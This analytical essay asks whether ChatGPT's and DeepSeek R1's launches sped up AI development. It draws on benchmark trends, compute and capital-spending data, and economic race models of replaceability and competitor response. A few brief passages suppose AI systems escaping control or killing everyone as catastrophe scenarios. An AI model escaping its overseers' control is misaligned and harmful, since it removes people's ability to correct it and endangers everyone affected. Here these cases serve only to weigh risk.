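Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives the figures that best fit a speed-up at R1. He estimated that horizons doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in the first part of 2025. But he used a handful of models on METR's older tasks, and he judged that progress in 2025 was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. The leading models that year included o3, which OpenAI had shown a month before R1 came out. R1 had a horizon of about 27 minutes on METR's older tasks, shorter than o1's 39.

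The series is of little use for testing whether ChatGPT sped up AI development, because it contains very few models from around November 2022 and METR did not re-measure any from before 2023 with its new tasks. People had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, so METR estimated the times for the rest. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that every task involved software engineering or research.

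Some of these weaknesses affect estimates of a model's ability more than they affect the dating of a break. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check could not test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also distort the trend.

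Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes the more basic objection that benchmarks overstate the length of real tasks AI can complete. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he reports that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that this task length grew much more slowly on OpenAI's real work between June and October 2026 than such estimates predict. Progress on real work may therefore have sped up less than progress on benchmarks, but his company data begin in 2026, too late to test the effect of either launch.

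### What changed in 2024

Reasoning models are the most likely explanation for the faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several curves on four measures of AI ability and compared how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, and for those three, the best predictions came from using one line for reasoning models and another for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

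The result held when the institute ran the comparison in several ways. One version spread each gain evenly over the time between record-setting releases, so that more frequent launches would not look like faster progress. Rivals merely launching more often after ChatGPT would therefore not have produced the result.

Within the same few months, developers built models that reason, made more use of reinforcement learning after the main training run, and used more computing power for each answer. The three measures on which progress sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, though only about a year of its data predates reasoning models.

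The ideas behind reasoning models predate ChatGPT. In early 2022, researchers at Google and Stanford published work on prompting language models to write out their steps and on training them on their own successful reasoning. ChatGPT's revenue and the investment that followed may have paid for OpenAI to apply these ideas at scale, but other companies also wanted models that were better at mathematics and code. R1 can't have started the trend, because DeepSeek was following OpenAI's o1, and R1 helped companies that were behind more than the leaders.

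Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published measurements of how well the company's successive models predict text after their initial training, before developers refine them. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later training and reasoning. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the pattern is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested on little text. If Zvi is right, more money did not visibly improve OpenAI's initial training for about three years after ChatGPT. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 in 2026, so the money may have taken that long to have an effect.

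Some of the speed-up may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised estimates, predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. While the share was tiny, a developer could multiply it many times by moving chips from other training, with little loss to that training. This redirection stops helping when there are few chips left to move.

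### Computing power and capital spending

Computing power is the easiest input to AI development to measure. According to the data Epoch AI published with its index, OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, released in May 2020, and 2.1 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4. That is a 68-fold increase in 2.8 years, or about 4.5-fold a year. The largest later training run in the data, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 24 times GPT-4's total in 2.3 years, or about 3.9-fold growth a year. GPT-5 used only about three times as many operations as GPT-4.

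By these figures, the growth of the largest runs did not speed up after ChatGPT. The estimates are loose (the range for GPT-4 alone is 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵), and they cover training runs but not the experiments that precede them. A steady growth rate can also require growing effort, because better chips provide only part of each increase in compute and each step therefore costs more than the last. Taboga cites estimates of $170 million for training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, each more than twice the figure for GPT-4. Without new money, growth would probably have slowed at some point.

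The figures below are the companies' capital spending by calendar year, in billions of dollars. They come from cash-flow statements and leave out leased equipment.

| Year | Microsoft | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | All four | Without Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 22 | 40 | 15 | 95 | 55 |
| 2021 | 23 | 25 | 61 | 19 | 128 | 67 |
| 2022 | 25 | 31 | 64 | 31 | 151 | 87 |
| 2023 | 35 | 32 | 53 | 27 | 147 | 94 |
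| 2024 | 56 | 53 | 83 | 37 | 229 | 146 |
| 2025 | 83 | 91 | 131 | 70 | 375 | 244 |

The four companies together spent slightly less in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT, than in 2022. Amazon distorts the total because it built warehouses heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. The other three still raised their spending by only 8% in 2023, after a 30% rise in 2022. Between 2020 and 2022, the three companies' spending grew by about 26% a year. At that rate they would have spent about $138 billion in 2024 and $173 billion in 2025, but they spent $146 billion and $244 billion. By this rough measure, their spending returned to its earlier trend in 2024 and rose well above it only in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT. However, two pandemic years make a poor baseline, and the totals don't show how much of the money went to AI.

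Nvidia's sales rose much sooner. Its data-centre revenue was $3.8 billion in the quarter to October 2022, just before ChatGPT, and $4.3 billion in the quarter to April 2023. It then reached $10.3 billion in the following quarter, five to eight months after ChatGPT, which is the sharpest break in any of the series. Since the four companies' total spending hardly changed that year, much of the money for those chips must have come from other buyers or from budgets for ordinary servers and buildings. ChatGPT therefore probably led the largest companies to redirect their spending in 2023 more than to increase it.

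Meta was already planning to spend more on AI before ChatGPT launched. On 26 October 2022 it told investors to expect capital spending of $34 billion to $39 billion in 2023, with AI accounting for nearly all the growth. It spent under $30 billion, as it cut costs and redesigned its data centres.

### The 2025 spending plans

R1 gave companies a reason to spend less. DeepSeek had trained it with about a fifth of the computing power used for GPT-4, and chip companies' shares fell sharply on 27 January 2025. The four companies announced their plans for the year within a five-week period, some before that date and some after.

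| Company | Plan | Announced | Days from 27 January | Spent in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80 billion in the year to June 2025 | 3 January | 24 before | $83 billion |
| Meta | $60–65 billion | 24 January | 3 before | $70 billion |
| Alphabet | About $75 billion | 4 February | 8 after | $91 billion |
| Amazon | About $105 billion | 6 February | 10 after | $131 billion |

Microsoft's plan came before R1's release, so it can't have been a reaction. Meta's came four days after the release but before the market fell, and Meta had already announced a $10 billion data centre in Louisiana in early December. Alphabet and Amazon published plans well above their 2024 spending just after the fall. Neither could have revised a budget of that size in ten days, so their figures mainly show that the fall did not lead them to cut their plans.

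The companies' later decisions are better evidence, because by then they had had more time to think. Meta raised its spending plan in April, and Alphabet raised its plan in July and again in October. All four companies spent more in 2025 than they had announced, though Microsoft's plan covered a different twelve months. If R1 had persuaded them that they needed fewer chips, they would have lowered their plans.

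Nvidia's quarterly revenue also kept climbing and reached $82 billion in the three months to April 2026. Taboga sees this as an example of the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper to use raises total consumption. Customers of the OpenRouter marketplace used 0.53 trillion tokens a week when R1 came out and 58 trillion a week eighteen months later. However, Nvidia's quarterly revenue had already risen by 69%, from $26 billion to $44 billion, in the year before R1 could have had much effect. It rose by 86% in the year after. R1 may have contributed to the faster growth, but so did reasoning models in general, which use far more tokens per answer, and agents that work through long tasks.

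### Did ChatGPT act through investment?

The main argument that ChatGPT sped up development is that it attracted money. It showed investors and executives that huge numbers of people would use a chatbot, so they funded developers, who ordered chips and used them to train stronger models a year or more later. Nvidia's 2023 sales are consistent with the chip orders. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 supports the funding step, reporting that private funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Private investment in AI as a whole fell that year, so some of the money had moved from other areas of AI.

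New companies are the strongest evidence that AI development sped up. Musk announced xAI in July 2023, and two years later it carried out the largest training run in Epoch's data. Mistral, a French developer, and Moonshot also started in 2023, as did DeepSeek, so ChatGPT may have helped to cause R1. An existing company may only move effort from one product to another, but a new company adds to the total effort unless its staff and money would have gone to the same work elsewhere.

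One counterargument is that developers were already scaling up before ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained GPT-4, Meta had planned its AI spending, and the largest training runs had been growing 4.5 times a year. High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, had reportedly bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips. Christiano thought people would eventually have stopped underrating language models anyway, and that if this had happened later, progress would have been slower at first but faster and more abrupt afterwards. If he is right, developers would later have made up much of the progress that ChatGPT brought forward, so the launch was closer to a temporary speedup than a lasting one.

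If ChatGPT's whole effect came through computing power, and that power grows 4.5-fold a year, Christiano's guess of a one-to-four-week speedup would make the largest training run on any given date 3% to 12% bigger than it would have been without ChatGPT. His critic's guess of eight to sixteen weeks would make it 26% to 59% bigger. Public estimates of GPT-4's computing power span a factor of five, so they can't distinguish either guess from zero. On the capabilities index, at 15 points a year, Christiano's guess comes to about 0.3 to 1.2 points and his critic's to about 2.3 to 4.6. Even the critic's figure is about the size of the uncertainty in a single model's score.

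### What data would separate the explanations

Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Budgets and chip orders dated before 30 November 2022 would show what each developer intended, and Meta's October forecast is a rare public example. The start dates of large training runs would help more than release dates, which also depend on testing and marketing. Quarterly figures for each company's research computing would show whether the most exposed firms changed course more than the others. Funding offers that start-ups received in the autumn of 2022 would show how much of the 2023 funding was already being arranged.

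Such records could help distinguish the two accounts. If ChatGPT only brought forward scaling that was already under way, spending should rise above the old plans for a year or two and then fall back to them. If ChatGPT caused a lasting acceleration, the gap between spending and the old plans should persist or widen.

A recent investigation suggests that even inside access may not settle the question. METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and reported on 5 November 2026 that its models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI, though that estimate is very uncertain. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)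 reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence before publication. Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up.

That speed-up began nearly three years after ChatGPT and nine months after R1, so neither launch is an obvious cause. METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025, its baseline, may have been unusually slow. The April 2024 break has the same problem, because the previous year was so flat that an ordinary rate of progress afterwards would have looked like an acceleration.

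## Would someone else have released it anyway?

Industry-wide trends are too blurred to show the effect of one launch, so a developer weighing a release has to estimate its effect from smaller pieces. Let *h* be the risk that the release adds directly, when people misuse the product or the product fails. Let *s* be the share of that risk that rivals would have supplied anyway with equivalent products of their own. Let *a* be the extra risk that the release provokes, because rivals launch sooner, develop faster or check less. The net effect is then

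*h*(1 − *s*) + *a*

Suppose that *h* is 1 and *s* is 0.8. Rivals would have supplied 80% of the risk anyway, so the developer adds only 0.2 directly. If the release provokes no response from rivals, *a* is 0 and the net effect is 0.2, the small effect that the replaceability argument relies on. If *a* is 0.3, the net effect is 0.5, and most of it comes from rivals' responses. If *a* is 1, the net effect is 1.2, so even a developer that took responsibility for its product's full risk of 1 would have underestimated the harm by ignoring its rivals.

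These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that replaceability can shrink only the first term, however large the second is. The second term could be negative if Altman was right that an early release discourages others. If *a* were −0.3, the release would reduce total risk by 0.1.

In practice, *s* depends mostly on how much later a rival would have released an equivalent. Suppose a product's risk builds up evenly over two years, until something better replaces it. If a rival would have released an equivalent three months later, its version would have covered 21 of the 24 months, so *s* is about 0.88. A six-month delay gives 0.75 and a one-year delay gives 0.5.

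### Rough values for ChatGPT and R1

The value of *s* for ChatGPT depends on what we imagine OpenAI holding back. If it had held back only the chatbot, Microsoft's new Bing would have reached the public within a few months, which puts *s* at 0.8 or more. But Bing ran on OpenAI's model, and if OpenAI had held back its models too, it is hard to say which company would have released a chatbot instead. Google had kept LaMDA from general release for 18 months, Anthropic had decided not to release Claude, and Baidu announced its chatbot only after seeing ChatGPT succeed.

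Karen Hao, in her book on OpenAI, doubts that anyone else would have released it. She reports that Jeff Dean urged Google to pool its computing power for one giant model after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers in 2020, and that Google's leaders did not act on this until ChatGPT alarmed them. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for such a project without first explaining what the product would be. She may overstate her case, since Meta was already planning large AI budgets in October 2022. But on her account, the delay could have been a year or more, and *s* could have been 0.5 or lower.

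The provoked risk was probably the larger part of ChatGPT's effect. A chatbot that couldn't do arithmetic carried little direct risk, so *h* was small. Google reacted by launching earlier, lowering its standard for fairness and merging its laboratories into one that worked on much stronger models. Even if ChatGPT caused only part of that, *a* could easily exceed *h*.

For R1, *s* looks high. OpenAI was already selling o1, and Moonshot released its own reasoning model on the same day. R1's main addition was that anyone could download and modify a model of that quality. Alibaba published Qwen3 about three months later, which would put *s* a little under 0.9. This estimate is probably too high, because Alibaba had R1 to study during those months, and any substitute that appears after a release may have benefited from it in the same way.

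R1's *a* seems small for the leading companies, whose strongest models did not come out any sooner. It was probably larger for companies behind them, which could now train their own models on R1's worked solutions. Some reactions also made products safer. For example, OpenAI tested gpt-oss more harshly.

*s* and *a* are likely to rise together, because the companies close behind a developer are best able both to replace its release and to react to it. A developer that can honestly claim a high *s* should therefore expect a high *a*, unless its rivals are already going as fast as they can.

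### How rivals respond in patent races

Economists have studied similar races since the 1970s, usually with a patent as the prize. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces this work to Glenn Loury (1979) and to Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980). In Loury's model, each firm pays for all its research at the start, and a bigger budget gives it a better chance of finishing first. An extra competitor leads each firm to spend less, because its chance of winning falls, but the invention still tends to arrive sooner because more firms are trying. Dasgupta and Stiglitz compared the pace of research under different market structures with the pace that would be best for society. Competing firms can go too fast, because each counts a prize taken from the others as a gain.

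Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) showed that Loury's result for the individual firm reverses if firms pay for research month by month until one wins, instead of committing the money upfront. Each firm then spends more when it has more rivals. AI developers pay in both ways, committing to data centres years ahead but paying for salaries, electricity and rented chips as they go.

In all these models each firm chooses its spending once, so none of them covers a firm that reacts to a competitor's launch. Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled firms that watch each other. In their 1985 model, progress doesn't depend on luck, and a firm that falls far enough behind gives up at once, which lets the leader finish at its own pace. Their 1987 model adds luck, so the laggard may keep going, but the leader works harder than the laggard, and both work harder as the gap between them closes. Drew Fudenberg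 and colleagues (1983) showed that a laggard might persist because it can hope to leap past the leader, for example by making a discovery before the leader notices.

A rival tends to try harder when it is close or can still overtake the leader, and to give up when it is far behind and can't. Google was close in November 2022. It had the technology and was behind only in users, so ChatGPT was unlikely to discourage it. Altman's hope of discouraging others made more sense for small companies that still had to raise money. R1 brought followers closer to the leaders, which on this theory should have made both groups work harder. Alibaba did rush out a model during a national holiday, but OpenAI's strongest model still came late.

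People in a laboratory game behaved somewhat differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player would suffer a setback if they won or tied, up to a limit of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

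Participants chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. This suggests that one player's speed can make another less careful, which is evidence about *a*. The evidence is tentative because the researchers found these patterns only in exploratory analysis, and their planned hypotheses, about the level of risk and people's attitudes to risk, both failed. The game also endangered only the player who took the risk, whereas a catastrophe caused by one AI developer could ruin all of them.

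Fudenberg and Koh add that shared danger to a race between two firms. Each firm can move at any speed up to a maximum, while safety knowledge improves at a steady, slower rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Suppose both firms' profits would grow 10% a year if they raced at top speed, and safety knowledge improves at half that speed. Slowing to match it would cut profit growth by 5 points, so both firms do better by slowing together if racing carries more than about a 5% chance of disaster each year.

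Each firm is still tempted to pull ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the danger is low, and that racing is not a stable outcome when the danger is high. In between, both racing and restraint are stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a related case where firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't observe each other well, each may keep racing, hoping the other will quit first.

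In that middle range, a launch that reveals no new technology can still matter by persuading everyone that the period of restraint is over. This fits Amodei's account of why Anthropic first held Claude back and then launched it. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A rumour about an unseen chatbot caused this kind of problem at OpenAI.

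### A prize and a shared danger

Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026) models such a race numerically in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three companies go through a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company puts a fixed share of its computing power into improving its models, 5% into safety research and the rest into serving customers. Putting a larger share into improving models means an earlier finish.

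Every company that survives the takeoff keeps an ordinary business, worth *B*. One of them also wins a prize for commercial leadership, worth Π, which Gan sets at three times *B*. Finishing earlier improves a company's odds of winning the prize, and the parameter κ measures by how much. Gan sets κ at 0.075 per month, so a one-month lead multiplies a company's odds against a given rival by about 1.08, and a one-year lead by about 2.5. A company that finishes a year ahead of two rivals tied with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three finish together.

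A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the businesses of all three. Each company accounts for a third of the total danger. Slower development reduces the danger by giving safety research more time to catch up. Gan calls the reduction from one more month of delay the value of a month, *V*.

Now take one company, level with two rivals, that considers finishing a month later.

1. It receives its money a month later, which costs *r*, or 0.25% of what it expects to earn.
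2. Its chance of the prize falls by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. With a prize of 3*B*, that costs 0.05*B*. The company expects to earn *B* plus a one-in-three chance of 3*B*, or 2*B* in all, so the loss is 2.5%.
3. The delay reduces only the company's own third of the danger, so it gains *V*/3.

The company accepts the delay only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, or *V* is at least 8.25%. For *N* companies, the point at which a racing company stops speeding up is

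*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here π, the prize's share of the industry's total value, is one half in this case. The first term is 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%. Of that, 0.25% is the ordinary cost of waiting, and the other 0.50% arises because each company ignores two-thirds of the benefit of its own delay. The second term is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%, and comes from competition for the prize. The total is 8.25% a month, which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

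A common rule that slows all three companies equally doesn't change any company's chance of winning the prize, and it is set with all the danger taken into account. Delay is then worthwhile whenever *V* is above 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower. In Gan's scenario, racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while companies under the common rule take 69 months with a 6% chance.

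Companies race harder when they have more competitors. With the same prize and business value, the threshold is 5.0% for two companies, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. With four, the companies put 95% of their computing into research, which is all that the safety share leaves. Once companies reach that limit, another company's launch can't speed up their research. This is the strongest case for a low *a*, and a developer making it would have to argue that its rivals are already at the limit.

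### When one company holds back

All three companies start at 50% research and a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan then makes one slow down and lets the other two choose their best response.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe risk, one company restrained | Catastrophe risk, all three bound | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
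| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one company holds back alone, it reduces the risk by less than a third as much as when the same restraint binds everyone. In the first row, the risk falls by 18 points. If the two rivals had stayed at 50%, Gan's figures imply a risk of about 61%, so about 14 of those points come from the restrained company's own slowdown and about 4 from its rivals slowing too. In the net-effect formula, this means that a company that races instead adds some danger directly and roughly a quarter as much again by provoking its rivals.

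When one company drops back, its rivals don't always slow down. Each rival's chance of winning the prize rises, say from 33% to 40%. A month's lead then changes its odds slightly more, because a lead matters most when a company's chance is near 50%, and this gives it a reason to speed up. But the rival also expects to earn more, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives it a reason to slow down. The size of the prize determines which effect is stronger. The following figures apply Gan's formula to three companies and show the gain from a one-month lead as a share of what the company expects to earn.

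| Prize compared with ordinary business | Gain at a 33% chance | Gain at a 40% chance | Rivals' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.25% | 1.29% | Speed up |
| 3 times as large | 2.50% | 2.45% | Slow slightly |
| 9 times as large | 3.75% | 3.52% | Slow |

More generally, rivals slow in response to a small restraint if Π/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. The threshold is 3 for three companies, 8 for four and 24 for six. Gan's scenario is exactly at the threshold, so a small restraint has no effect on rivals and only a large one makes them slow. In a crowded industry, the prize would have to be far larger than everything else the companies own before one company's restraint made the others slow.

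Gan assumes most of the inputs rather than estimating them from what AI companies have done. The 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the three companies come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half their computing into research, and sets κ to produce that result. As Gan acknowledges, the prize therefore explains so much of the race largely because the other motives are too weak to produce the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the racing threshold falls from 8.3% to 1.7%. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed race.

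Two other assumptions affect replaceability. Each company chooses one research share and keeps it, so no launch in the model comes as a surprise. The danger from each company also adds to the total, so when one holds back, its contribution disappears and no rival replaces it, which amounts to setting *s* to zero. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the danger depends only on the most advanced firm, so if one of two equally advanced firms stops and the other races on, the danger is unchanged and *s* is 1. How replaceable a developer is therefore depends on whether the harm comes from the best system anyone has built or from every system in use, which the theory doesn't settle.

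### "Holding back would only hand the lead to others"

Companies have written this position into their safety policies. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks weigh their risks against competitors' models. They list Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, though Amazon's wording is vague. Google DeepMind writes in its policy that the social value of some safeguards is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied". The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that a fixed standard could handicap a developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

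The best argument for this view is that some safeguards are wasted if a similar model is available without them. If any criminal can carry out a misuse with a competitor's model, a company that spends months blocking it loses time without protecting anyone. Another argument is that slower progress lets chips accumulate, so that AI later advances in a sudden and more disruptive jump. Christiano recalls that people at OpenAI worried about this early on, and he thinks in hindsight that the effect was real.

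Anthropic's costly delay of Claude supports the claim that a company loses commercially by holding back. There is less support for the claim that holding back gains nothing. Amodei claims that the delay gave the world a few extra months, and no competitor quickly released a similar chatbot while Google held back LaMDA.

The claim that someone else would have released it anyway is better supported for R1, because R1 had close substitutes. It is less well supported for R1's open weights, since OpenAI returned to publishing open weights only after R1's release.

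### "Each entrant quickens the rest"

Critics reply that the calculation behind replaceability is wrong even if rivals' reactions are ignored. *marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, asks whether a laboratory with a 1% monthly chance of causing a pandemic would be excused because another laboratory is equally careless. It also argues that a developer can make its "marginal" risk, the risk it adds to what already exists, look as small as it likes by advancing at the same speed in smaller steps. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

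The post first claimed that with three to ten developers, each one must account for between a third and a tenth of the risk. A reader replied with a counterexample in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and whichever gets there first has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is then 89.28%, compared with 86.4% for two developers, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points. The author conceded that the original claim was too simple, though it is roughly right when each developer's risk is small.

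But the reader's example does not excuse the developers. Each of the three can truthfully say that it adds 2.88 points of risk, and those contributions sum to 8.64. No developer's figure includes the remaining 80 or so points, although all of them would vanish if the three agreed to stop. A developer's marginal risk is the right figure for its decision only if that decision doesn't affect whether the others would stop too.

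Williams and colleagues test the claim that a company can lower its safeguards to a competitor's level without adding to total risk. They argue that this holds for deliberate misuse only if criminals know about the competitor's unsafe model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely, since models have different strengths. The claim is even weaker for accidents, which increase with the number of users. If two systems each have a 1% chance of escaping control, running both roughly doubles the risk.

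The paper adds that a company may misjudge its competitor, because it can't see all of the competitor's safeguards and finds even its own models hard to evaluate. It compares the excuse that someone else would have released the model anyway to one that asbestos mines could make. If a worker develops cancer after working in five mines, and exposure in any two would have been enough, each mine could argue that its own carelessness made no difference. Some courts would still hold all five liable.

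The answer also depends on what a new model is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers don't consistently specify whether they compare it with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends that companies or regulators decide how much risk is tolerable before they measure how much a model adds, so that small increases don't accumulate unnoticed.

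ChatGPT is the critics' best example, because several new companies followed it and Google's internal messages link its lower fairness standard to the race. R1 is a weaker example, because most of the loosening that came after it had earlier precedents. Critics can answer that the leading companies were already racing by 2025, so they had little restraint left for R1 to remove. If so, each new entrant has less effect as a race intensifies, and "each entrant quickens the rest" is true mainly of the early ones.

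### "It depends on what the release reveals"

A third view is that a release changes rivals' behaviour only as far as they learn something new from it. GPT-3 had excited researchers without changing their employers' strategies. ChatGPT ran on similar technology, but rivals learned from it how many people wanted a chatbot and would forgive its mistakes.

On this view, the size of *a* depends on how soon rivals would have learned the same thing another way. If they would have learned it from GPT-4, as Christiano thought likely, they learned it about three and a half months early because of ChatGPT. If Bing had come first and attracted as few extra users as it did in reality, they might have learned it much later.

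Companies learned different things from R1. OpenAI already knew how to build a reasoning model, but DeepSeek's published method gave smaller companies a shortcut. This view fits the evidence better than either of the other positions, since R1 helped followers more than leaders. It also explains why Kimi K3, which performed about as well as people expected of Chinese models, disrupted rivals less.

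The view has trouble explaining why companies react to what they already know. Altman warned his staff about Google before Gemini 3 came out, and still declared a code red two weeks after the launch. OpenAI learned little from the launch about what Google could do, but it gave ChatGPT's users a reason to leave. News of a competitor's intentions alone can also have a large effect, as the rumour about Anthropic's chatbot apparently did at OpenAI.
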